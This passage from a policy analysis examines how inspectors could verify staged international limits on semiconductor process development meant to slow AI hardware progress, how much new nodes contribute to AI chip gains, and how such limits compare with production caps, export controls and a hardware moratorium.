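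Inspectors can't replace this count with an estimate of capacity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make. That estimate helps enforce a limit on production, but not a small cap on tests. If one EUV machine exposes 150 wafers an hour and a process has 20 EUV layers, the machine could handle 5,400 wafers a month (150 × 24 × 30 / 20), which is 54 times a cap of 100 a month.

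An advanced chip needs dozens of photomasks (the patterned plates used in lithography machines) because each layer requires at least one. Inspectors could number the masks, keep them in a monitored store and record each time the fab takes one out. A new chip design or a process with more closely spaced transistors requires a new set of masks, but a change in materials or temperature doesn't.

Engineers could also put experimental circuits on the masks for a permitted product. Chipmakers already put test structures in the narrow strips between chips where the saw will cut. For a few wafers, an electron-beam machine could write the pattern without a mask. Masks are very sensitive because they contain customers' designs, but counting them in closed boxes reveals little more than how many designs the fab is working on.

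*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further, for a special security chip that several governments would need to trust. It suggests locking the manufacturing machines to one design, so that an international representative would have to authorise each machine to make any other design. That would be impractical for a fab with hundreds of customers' designs, but lithography machines could perhaps accept only registered masks.

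### Machine logs and service records

A fab's software records which steps each box of wafers has been through, on which machines and with which settings. The machines separately record temperature, pressure and gas flow. These logs are the best evidence of hidden development because they would show, for example, that a few boxes left the usual route or went through a heating step the fab used for nothing else.

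A fab's process records are the evidence a chipmaker would least want to share, because they contain most of the process recipe. The fab also controls these records, so it could give an experimental step the name of an ordinary one or keep two sets of records.

Inspectors could detect later changes to the fab's logs without reading them in full. Each day, the fab would give them a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters even one digit. Inspectors could not reconstruct the logs from this code. They could later ask to see the records of a few randomly chosen boxes on the fab's own screens and check that the fingerprints match. This would expose later edits, but not records that were false from the start.

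To catch false records, inspectors need information from outside the fab, such as the service records of its lithography machines. A fab that makes 15,000 wafers a month with 20 EUV layers each should print about 300,000 wafer layers a month. If the machines' counters showed 330,000, the fab would have to explain the difference. But 100 hidden wafers would add only 2,000 layers, or less than 1%, which the fab could pass off as repeats after printing errors.

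Service records are more useful for checking limits on the machines themselves, since they show when ASML installed an upgrade or moved a machine. Sharing them would expose how heavily the fab uses its machines and how often the machines break down, as well as some of ASML's own secrets. A fab that did its own maintenance could falsify the records. China might also distrust records from ASML, a Dutch company that has to follow Western export rules.

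### Examining wafers

Inspectors can sample wafers instead of relying on records. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to check for agreed hardware controls. They don't discuss process limits, but inspectors could use similar samples to check both the controls and the limits.

An electron microscope image of a thin slice of a chip shows the spacing of the gates and wires, whether the transistors have fins or sheets, and which side of the wafer carries power. It doesn't show the temperatures and gas flows used to make the chip, so it exposes much less than the logs do. Specialist companies already buy phones and cut up their processors for paying clients, so a sample from a chip on sale reveals little new, but one from an unreleased chip could reveal a lot.

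This work is too slow to do on every chip. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which is about tampering in finished chips, recommends quick automated screening for most devices, closer tests for a few, and full laboratory examination for even fewer.

How many wafers would inspectors have to take? If they sample a share f of all boxes at random, and k boxes contain restricted wafers, their chance of choosing at least one of those boxes is roughly

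P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

The table assumes that inspectors take one wafer from 5% of the boxes each month, or 100 of the 2,000.

| Hidden work | Restricted boxes | Chance of sampling at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wafers in one month | 4 | 19% |
| 500 wafers in one month | 20 | 64% |
| 100 wafers a month for a year | 48 | 91% |
| 2,500 wafers in one month | 100 | 99% |

Sampling would probably miss a short experiment but catch a programme that continued for a year. This assumes that the fab can't hide a box of wafers until the inspectors leave, so they would also need accurate records of the fab's wafers. At about $20,000 a wafer, the samples would cost $2 million a month.

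### Cameras, staff and suppliers

The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. In a fab, these would work best for detecting activities that are banned outright. A seal could show whether anyone had used a forbidden High-NA machine, and a camera could watch the door between a pilot line and the main fab. Neither would reveal much about what a working machine is doing, because every process looks the same from outside. A fab could also move its experiment to an unsealed machine. Even so, cameras would record how many machines of each type the fab has, which could reveal its bottlenecks to a competitor.

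Monitoring the perimeter would help less at a fab than it did at missile factories. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 INF Treaty, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile as they left certain plants. But a box of wafers is small enough to carry out in the boot of a car, and experimental results can be sent by email.

Inspectors can learn from staff what camera footage doesn't show, such as why a box took an unusual route. The MIRI draft proposes that US and Chinese officials interview researchers and that auditors work inside high-risk organisations. But a researcher's own government could supervise the interview, which might discourage honesty. A company could also divide an experiment so that few people knew its purpose. The draft tries to make up for these weaknesses with confidential reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers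 and a rule that employers can't enforce secrecy agreements against them. Any of these conversations could reveal trade secrets unrelated to the limit, so inspectors would need questions agreed in advance.

Suppliers often learn of a new process early because they help develop it. Only a few companies make the blank plates for EUV masks, for example, and an order for an unusual type might be a sign of a new process. A fab could avoid detection by stockpiling materials, ordering through another company or using domestic suppliers. Checking suppliers' records would also expose their customers' plans.

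No single check here is reliable enough on its own. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about protecting chips from tampering during manufacture, and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors and their hosts agree on rules that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, lets a host cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. Inspectors may also choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them.

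A fab could put a wafer into a sealed measuring station that reports only whether the transistor density is above the permitted figure. The fab might worry that the station recorded more than it reported, and inspectors might worry that the fab had rigged it. One way to reassure both is to build several identical stations and let each side choose one at random to take apart.

With tools like this, inspectors could confirm many limits without learning the recipe. They could count wafers, masks and finished packages, check the type of a lithography machine, and measure density and transistor structure. They couldn't tell whether engineers had changed a setting, or why, without seeing at least part of the recipe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that verification may be reasonable for low-sensitivity data, such as overall traffic patterns, but impractical for state secrets or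 the Coca-Cola formula. A process recipe is much closer to the Coca-Cola formula, so drafters should limit things that inspectors can measure without seeing the recipe.

The MIRI draft requires inspectors to report only relevant information, but its technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. If an inspector wrote down part of TSMC's recipe and filed it, both governments would get it, which TSMC and Samsung could hardly accept.

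Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral verification bodies and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data. But neutral experts may be hard to find, because most people who could recognise a disguised 2 nm process learned to do so at a chipmaker or one of its suppliers. An agreement could bar inspectors from returning to the industry for several years, but then fewer good engineers would want the job.

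### A permitted process and a forbidden variant

Suppose a fab runs a registered 2 nm process, and an agreement treats any version that uses over 10% less power at the same speed as a new process. Engineers want to secretly develop a version that uses 12% less. They change the materials around the transistor's gate and the temperature of one heating step. The spacing, structure, masks and machines stay the same.

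| Check | What inspectors would find |
|---|---|
| Wafer account | No discrepancy, if the fab reports the wafers as ordinary production |
| Photomasks | The usual set |
| Lithography service records | The usual number of exposures |
| Electron microscope | The usual spacing and structure, perhaps with slightly different films |
| Machine logs | Different settings, if the logs are honest |
| Electrical test | Less power at the same speed |

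The electrical test is the most promising, because it measures what the agreement limits. Fabs already put small circuits called ring oscillators in the strips between chips. A ring oscillator switches on and off continuously, so its frequency shows how fast the transistors are, and its current shows how much power they use. The test doesn't damage the chips. Every finished wafer could therefore pass through a jointly controlled tester that reported only whether the results were within the registered limits. Inspectors would examine any wafer that the fab scrapped before the test. (This arrangement comes from no published proposal.)

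A determined fab could still design the oscillators to perform worse than the transistors in the chips. It could also avoid making the forbidden version until very late in development. Fabs constantly run experiments in which half the wafers in a box get the usual settings and the other half get one change. If four such changes each cut power use by 3%, each would be legal alone, but together they would cut it by 11.5% (1 − 0.97⁴). Engineers could test the changes separately, combine them in a simulation, and break the rule only when they first made all four on the same wafer.

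The fab would still need to run the changes together, since they might interfere with each other, and the tester would have a good chance of detecting the new version once it reached volume production. So inspectors could probably stop the fab from using the new version at scale, but not from learning most of what it needed to know to make it.

New centrifuges are easier to check for than new chip processes because a new type of centrifuge needs a different rotor, and inspectors can count rotors. A chip process is a long series of settings on machines that other processes also use, and a fab can change those settings without adding or removing equipment.

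Counting still works when the restricted activity needs its own hardware. Inspectors could count High-NA machines, stacks of HBM, finished AI packages, and wafers on a separate pilot line. An agreement could require companies to do all complete runs of a restricted process in a named building with its own machines, as Iran had to test centrifuges at named sites. Inspectors would count the boxes of wafers entering and leaving the building, and any wafer from the restricted process found elsewhere would be a violation.

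Separate lines would be expensive, because a single EUV machine costs very roughly $200 million. They would also conflict with how companies work now, since Intel probably uses its main development fab for both research and products. And they wouldn't prevent the four small changes in the example, each of which looks like ordinary improvement of a permitted process.

### What the published ratings cover

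Researchers have rated fab inspections as fairly feasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and the later *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* give different ratings, though both come from MIRI.

| Measure | Scher and Thiergart | *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and monitoring fabs | High, under a year | Medium |
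| Finding new or unregistered fabs | High, under a year | High |
| Tracking or restricting equipment and materials | Medium, one to three years | Medium |

The two papers may rate inspections differently mainly because they define their ratings differently. Scher and Thiergart use "High" when they know of no major technological hurdle, even if some details are awkward. They assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. In the later paper, "Medium" means that a measure needs significant effort before anyone could use it. Inspections could fit both definitions, because the methods exist but no international body has a trained team of fab inspectors.

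Neither rating covers the hard case above. Scher and Thiergart have in mind using inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check a fab's capacity, its output and any agreed controls built into the chips. The later paper's examples concern the number and design of chips. Checking whether engineers have improved a process is a different and probably harder task.

Inspections also get less attention than other measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only three included fab inspections, while six included some form of chip production tracking.

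### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. But if better algorithms let developers build dangerous AI with fewer or weaker chips, a country could break an agreement with a smaller, simpler fab, which it might be able to hide.

Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten think secret data centres would become impossible to find before secret fabs did, because the fabs would still be larger. They recommend tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips.

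A development site could be much smaller than the fabs they discuss, since it needs few wafers and no commercial yield. They estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts. One EUV machine uses roughly one megawatt, so a site with a single machine might stay below that level, even with the other equipment it needed. (The comparison is loose, because a clean room and a data centre look different from above.)

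An EUV machine would be harder to hide than the building that houses it. ASML knows where it delivered each machine, and the machines need regular parts and service. A secret site would need a diverted machine that could run without ASML's help, or one that a government had built itself. Work that doesn't need EUV, including much of advanced packaging, would be easier to conceal.

Another approach is to monitor the people who work in the chip industry. Scher and colleagues count 896,000 employees at ten large chip and equipment companies, and estimate about a million across all the most relevant companies. They suggest monitoring companies instead of individuals, because chipmakers depend on so many other companies that a small rogue group would struggle to build its own fab.

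This makes sense for secret fabs, but it helps less when the company itself is hiding the work. Scher and colleagues also estimate that only a few thousand of these people may be crucial researchers. Tracking where that smaller group works would be more realistic. If thirty lithography specialists left their jobs and stopped publishing, investigators would have a reason to look closer.

The MIRI draft would require a country to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The Iran deal allowed disputes over access to take up to 24 days. That might be soon enough to find a secret EUV line, because an EUV machine takes months to install and would be hard to remove without leaving traces. But even 24 hours is too long if inspectors are looking for four boxes of wafers in an ordinary fab, because someone could remove them before the inspectors arrive.

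Politics could also prevent an inspection. The MIRI draft requires consensus in its Executive Council, so either the United States or China could block a visit to its own fabs. AMC Insights (2026) notes that governments have historically not requested such inspections when the violator had a powerful ally. It recommends automatic triggers based on unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make an accusation. A wafer account could provide a similar trigger for fabs. For example, inspectors could visit without the Council's approval if more than 50 wafers were missing at the end of a month.

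## The argument for staged limits, premise by premise

Inspections like these would be expensive and would put trade secrets at risk, so governments would need a strong reason to accept them. No published text makes the full case for staged limits on chip development, but its strongest version would probably run as follows:

- Better chips make dangerous AI cheaper to develop or easier to hide.
- Limits on the number of chips, or on what people do with them, are not enough.
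- Staged limits would slow down what chip engineers learn.
- Enough civilian work could continue.
- The main chip-making countries could accept the limits.

The argument needs all five premises, and some have much better support than others.

### Cheaper and easier to hide

Computing power for AI has become much cheaper. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 of Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. In calculations with 16-bit numbers, which developers often use to train AI, performance per chip doubled every 1.43 years and performance per dollar rose by 41% a year. At that rate, the same budget buys twice as much computing power after about two years. (Epoch AI, which looked at a wider range of chips, found a rise of 30% a year per dollar.)

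Better chips also use less electricity for the same work, which is one of MIRI's reasons for restricting chip research. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use up to 7 megawatts, and perhaps 14 with servers and cooling. The larger figure is above the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data centre. A cut in power use like A14's 25% to 30% would bring the 14 megawatts down to about 10, and a second such cut would bring it to about 7.

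MIRI's other reason is that monitoring is feasible largely because advanced chipmaking is complex and few companies can do it. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop research into new ways to make untracked AI chips. They would also consider restricting research on consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently.

This is a good reason to restrict simpler manufacturing methods but not the next node. New nodes have usually made the industry more concentrated. *Slowing Moore's Law*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reproduces a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers at 130 nm but only five at 22/20 nm. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make 2 nm-class chips in volume. If the leaders stopped at 2 nm for ten years, other companies would have time to learn the process, and inspectors would have more fabs to watch.

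The electricity savings are also a reason not to restrict better chips. A data centre that uses 100 megawatts for a fixed amount of work might save 25 to 30 megawatts with an improvement like A14. But AI developers rarely keep the amount of work fixed, and where electricity is scarce they would probably use the savings to run more chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power rating of Nvidia's top chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025, even though chips did far more work per watt. The savings would be real if an agreement capped how much computing each data centre did, but the more efficient chips would also make it easier to hide a data centre that broke the cap.

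### How much of the progress comes from the node

A limit on new processes would slow progress in AI hardware only to the extent that new processes drive that progress. The most detailed public breakdown of the gains comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) compares Nvidia's K20X chip from 2012 with the B200 from 2024 and reports that the newer chip runs AI models 5,000 times as fast. The gains from each source multiply, so the last column converts them into doublings, which can be added.

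| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros in the calculation | 2 | 1.0 |
| More silicon per chip | 2 | 1.0 |
| All together | 4,800 | 12.2 |

By this count, the process contributed about 13% of the progress. Most of the rest came from design. For example, Dally estimates that a simple instruction uses 1.5 picojoules for arithmetic and 30 for fetching and decoding the instruction and its numbers. An instruction for Nvidia's Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole tables of numbers, uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic with a similar overhead.

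Dally had given a similar breakdown the year before in a talk at the Hot Chips conference, *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), which credits chip process improvements with a factor of 2.5 out of a 1,000-fold gain in ten years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* counted this among the talk's most "eyebrow-raising claims".

Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC to make them, so Dally has some interest in crediting design. His total also mixes number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise this practice because 4-bit arithmetic is much less precise than 32-bit arithmetic and can't always replace it. Excluding the gain from shorter numbers, the process accounts for 1.6 of 7.2 doublings, or 22%.

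Even that probably understates the node's importance, because many of the design improvements needed room on the chip. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors on 561 square millimetres, while the H100 has 80 billion on 814, nearly eight times as many per square millimetre. At the K20X's density, an H100 would cover about 6,300 square millimetres, more than seven times what a lithography machine can print in one exposure. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), a study of more than 4,000 processors, concludes that smaller transistors were essential both for fitting more of them on a chip and for cutting the energy each uses.

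If the node gets credit for the whole eightfold gain in density, it provided three of the 12 doublings, or about a quarter. A fair estimate is therefore between an eighth and a quarter, or up to two-fifths if the gain from shorter numbers is left out. These fractions are not Dally's. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) likewise argues that better processes alone can't meet AI's demand for computing, and that packaging has been critical.

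The node may matter more in future, because engineers have little room left to reduce numerical precision. They have already gone from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, and two more halvings would reach a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that AI chips will keep improving at the past rate, because many of the gains came from short-term solutions like this. But they also found that memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.4 years, less than half as fast as 16-bit performance. Memory bandwidth increasingly limits performance, so a limit on HBM and packaging might slow AI hardware more than a limit on the node would.

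### What slower hardware would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slower supply of computing power would delay AI. They measured progress by the time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for a task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

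In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the total, then

growth of time horizon = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power

Here k measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training, λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. All three are constants, so if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

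As a partial test, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

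They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, so these dates are probably too late. But faster progress doesn't by itself refute the link between time horizon and computing power.

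These delays do not measure what would happen if chip processes stopped improving. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that computing power per dollar would keep growing at its rate since 2018, and that only spending would slow. A halt at the current node would do roughly the opposite, because companies could keep spending more while computing power per dollar grew more slowly.

Their model still allows a rough estimate. Suppose that spending doubles every year and that performance per dollar doubles every two years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply. Computing power then doubles about one and a half times a year. If the node provides between an eighth and a quarter of the hardware improvement, stopping it would push a milestone that is four years away back by two to four months. Stopping all improvement in performance per dollar would push it back by two years. (This calculation is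 not from Whitfill and colleagues, and the growth in spending is an assumption.)

A common objection to limiting hardware is that algorithms will improve anyway. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient every year, more than the gain Dally credits to the manufacturing process over 12 years. But in their model, algorithms improve through experiments that need computing power, so slower hardware would slow that improvement too. They deliberately leave out the possibility that AI systems could speed up their own development without more computing power, in which case a limit on hardware would have very little effect.

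Slower hardware could also lead researchers to put more effort into algorithms. Gwern made a similar point about two routes to advanced AI, copying a human brain in software and writing an intelligent program directly. Copying a brain would need more computing power, so slower hardware would make it more likely that the written program came first.

### Whether limits on production and use would be enough

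The MIRI draft would restrict chips heavily even without its clauses on research. Inspectors would monitor how data centres use their chips, and operators would have to switch chips off if inspectors couldn't verify their use. One method is to connect the chips with slow network cables, which are good enough for running existing AI models but not for training new ones. If the monitoring and the draft's optional cap on annual chip output both worked, better chips would do little harm, and a limit on research would add a burden for little benefit.

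The case for going further depends on what happens if the agreement fails. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after two years, the extra chips cut that to 5.74 months, although the gap in AI capability hasn't changed. The leading country then has less time to notice and respond, so both must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of them.

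If computing power grew half as fast and nothing else in the example changed, Gan's equations imply that the agreement would last about 42 months. This seems to support limits on hardware, though a limit on production would extend the agreement far more than a limit on node progress. Stopping only node progress would add just a month or two, because most of the growth in the example has to come from other improvements and from more chips. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and several of its inputs are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

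So a production limit is the main alternative to a staged limit, provided that it caps total computing performance instead of the number of chips. Chips that were twice as fast would then use up the allowance twice as quickly. A secret data centre would still benefit from more efficient chips, and a country that left the agreement could start making the better chips its engineers had developed while it was a member. The Iran deal's testing limits were meant to reduce the second problem, but a new fab takes years to build and equip, so other governments would have some warning unless the country converted existing fabs.

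Having less computing power after a pause might not even be safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that pauses while its computing power keeps growing and then moves through the next stages of AI development faster. In that model, an early pause can reduce the total risk because the company spends less time with dangerous systems it doesn't yet know how to control. A pause that starts after month 12.8 of the 18-month scenario raises the risk. But the result assumes that risk rises only in proportion to speed. If rapid development is disproportionately dangerous, the extra computing power does harm, which is why the AI Futures Project warns against letting unused computing power build up under an agreement.

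### What export controls show about slowing engineers down

The nuclear deal's limits delayed Iran's IR-6 centrifuge for roughly as long as they were in force, but that is a single case in a different technology. US export controls on China offer evidence from the chip industry. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and ASML has never been able to sell EUV machines there.

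China kept advancing without EUV, but its chips were expensive and its yields were low. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for its 7 nm and 5 nm processes, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield of Huawei's newest AI chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40%. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

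The missing machines did more to keep China from making many AI chips than from making a good one. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that Nvidia's H200 is only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. But they cite an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027.

Staged limits would also mainly affect the move from making a few good chips to making many, so this is mildly encouraging. But the two policies restrict different things. Chinese engineers can run unlimited experiments but lack the best machines, whereas under a staged limit TSMC's engineers would have the machines but could run only a few experiments. A country that can't buy a machine has a strong reason to build its own, while one that has agreed to a limit has no such reason unless it plans to break the agreement. However, inspectors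 can only detect violations, whereas the lack of an EUV machine physically prevents the work.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that export controls last. Britain once banned exports of textile machinery and know-how, but the technology spread to the United States and continental Europe. They also point out that Chinese companies can rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and that shortages encourage invention. DeepSeek, for instance, reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, by working around this limit.

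The controls on finished chips have changed too often to provide a clean test. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the total processing performance of the best one Nvidia could sell to China under the 2025 rules. That ratio fell to 3.54 after the US government agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defends that decision. It argues that strict controls make American companies lose sales in the world's largest chip market and help Chinese chips replace theirs, citing GLM-5, a Chinese AI model whose developer used only domestic chips. It also argues that AI progress had reached a plateau, so there was less to gain from holding China back. Evidence from ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar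 puzzle environments, has since weakened the plateau argument. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The commercial argument doesn't depend on the plateau, but it concerns controls that restrict one country. An agreement that covered every chipmaker would not shift sales to a rival in the same way.

### Whether enough civilian work could continue

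Most chip research could continue under the illustrative schedule, but phones and ordinary computers would get a process like A14 about two and a half years later. Supporters can reply that current phones work well and that limits on HBM and packaging would affect far fewer civilian products.

Restrictions on AI chips might harm science less than one would expect. Many physical simulations need 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia has been giving less chip space to the circuits that handle them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's top chips peaked with the H100 in 2022. In 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. But the AMD chip also uses HBM and advanced packaging, so a limit on either could hold back its successors too. An exemption for chips that are fast at 64-bit arithmetic but slow at the short formats AI uses would help,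 if designers were willing to make them.

The size of the civilian loss is hard to predict because nobody knows what people would do with better processors. The premise is therefore plausible for a delay of two or three years but much weaker for a limit lasting decades.

### Whether chip-making countries would accept it

Iran was repeating work that other countries had already done. Its IR-1 was based on a European design from the 1970s, and Russia and western Europe had long used much better centrifuges. Negotiators therefore had a good idea of what Iran would learn at each step and how much enrichment capacity it would gain. The delay also did very little harm to the rest of the world, which could go on using and improving better machines.

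No company has mass-produced chips on a 1 nm-class process, so nobody can say how many wafers it would take to develop one or how much it would help AI. A wafer cap could therefore be too high to slow the work, or so low that it might stop it completely. Chip leaders would also give up products that they expect to be very profitable, whereas Iran had no centrifuge export business to lose and received sanctions relief in return for its limits. It isn't clear what anyone could offer Taiwan, whose most valuable company makes most of the world's advanced chips.

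A pause at the frontier would also let followers catch up. Governments could set a common ceiling, perhaps at 2 nm, and let everyone develop processes up to it. China would probably like this, since SMIC could use the pause to close the gap, but the United States has spent four years trying to prevent that. Or governments could freeze each country at its current level, which would preserve the American and Taiwanese lead and require China to accept an inferior position for as long as the agreement lasted. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly limited Japan to a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave.

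Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, is more optimistic about a freeze. Harpaz argues that China's government cares most about staying in power, which an uncontrollable AI would threaten, and that China, which is two or three chip generations behind, should welcome an agreement that keeps the gap from growing. China has joined arms control treaties when it thought they served its interests. But the Shenzhen EUV project suggests that its leaders expect to close the gap, which would make a freeze much less attractive to them.

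Catching up might take longer than the gap suggests. In Gan's model, a follower progresses by doing its own research and learning from the leader, and as it gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader. This is why closing the six-month gap takes 12 months. Something similar may happen in chipmaking, where followers learn from suppliers, published papers and engineers who change jobs. However, Gan chose the numbers for AI development, not chips.

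The cost of monitoring could determine whether an agreement is worth having. In Gan's example, doubling that cost makes the agreement not worth having even on the first day. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the harm from revealing secrets. In a fab, where much of the recipe can be learned from machine logs, that harm could outweigh the resources spent.

A government's view will depend mostly on how dangerous it thinks advanced AI is. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist yet. If the United States and China came to believe they faced a real risk of extinction, they might accept much commercial damage and some industrial espionage, but they would probably start with chips and data centres, which they can limit more directly.

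### The alternatives

Governments that wanted to slow AI hardware, or decided not to, would have at least five options.

| Option | What it would stop or slow | What could continue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on hardware | Nothing | All research and production | Limits on AI itself become harder to enforce as chips improve |
| Monitoring of production and use, with a cap on output | Growth in AI computing power and forbidden uses of it | Chip research | Better designs are ready if the agreement breaks down |
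| Staged limits on development | The work of making new processes reliable | Small experiments and existing processes | Inspectors could miss small experiments in a working fab |
| Ban on fabrication advances | All progress in making AI-relevant chips | Production with existing methods | It could forbid everyday work on yield |
| Full hardware moratorium | Production of new AI chips | Use of existing AI chips | Very high economic cost |

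Gwern gives the clearest argument that a ban on fabrication advances would work. If all research ended, manufacturers could still make existing methods somewhat more efficient, but the gains would soon level off. The industry would also struggle to escape regulation by moving to many small fabs, because chips are affordable only when huge factories make them in volume. Gwern claims to have shown only that slowing Moore's law is feasible, not that it would be a good idea, and concedes that slower economic growth causes deaths.

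Dally's breakdown suggests that gains in AI chips would take longer to level off than Gwern expected, because so much of the progress came from design. A ban would have to cover design too, as Article VIII does. That would make the ban more complete but harder to verify, because design is done on computers and inspectors can hardly see it.

Knaan Harpaz proposes a full hardware moratorium, a halt to making and selling new AI chips for data centres that train AI. The argument starts from open models, which anyone can download and cheaply strip of their safety training. These models trail the best closed ones by three to eighteen months, so even perfect safety work at the leading companies would gain little time. Harpaz regards hardware as the only part of AI development that governments can physically control, because algorithms spread freely and data centres are easier to hide than chip factories.

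A moratorium would slow AI far more than a limit on new nodes, since the number of chips would stop growing. It would also remove the need to decide when a changed process counts as a new one. But companies use the same chips to train AI, run it and do scientific work, so a ban on chips for training would in practice cover nearly all of them. Knaan Harpaz accepts that this would cost trillions of dollars and probably cause a recession. Harpaz also names two other weaknesses: existing chips may already be enough to train dangerous models, and better algorithms could reduce the need for new chips. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a long moratorium would eventually shrink the stock.

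MIRI prefers to let production continue under monitoring. *If Anyone Builds It* says this is feasible partly because most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run. If monitoring failed, the fallback would be to ban all new AI chips. Letting countries make and use chips under supervision also gives them a reason to join, which a moratorium doesn't.

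No limit on hardware is the best choice if advanced AI isn't very dangerous, or if algorithms will soon make hardware unimportant. It preserves the energy savings and civilian benefits and spares chipmakers the inspections. It would be a poor choice if governments were serious about limiting AI, because 10,000 H100s' worth of computing power would fit into a smaller and less visible building every year.

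Monitoring with a cap on total performance seems the best starting point of the five. It limits the number of chips, which matters more than the node, and inspectors can count chips without learning a fab's recipes. Staged limits could add some protection against a collapse of the agreement, especially for HBM and packaging. If the node's share of progress is between an eighth and a quarter, staged limits on new processes alone would delay AI by only months over several years.
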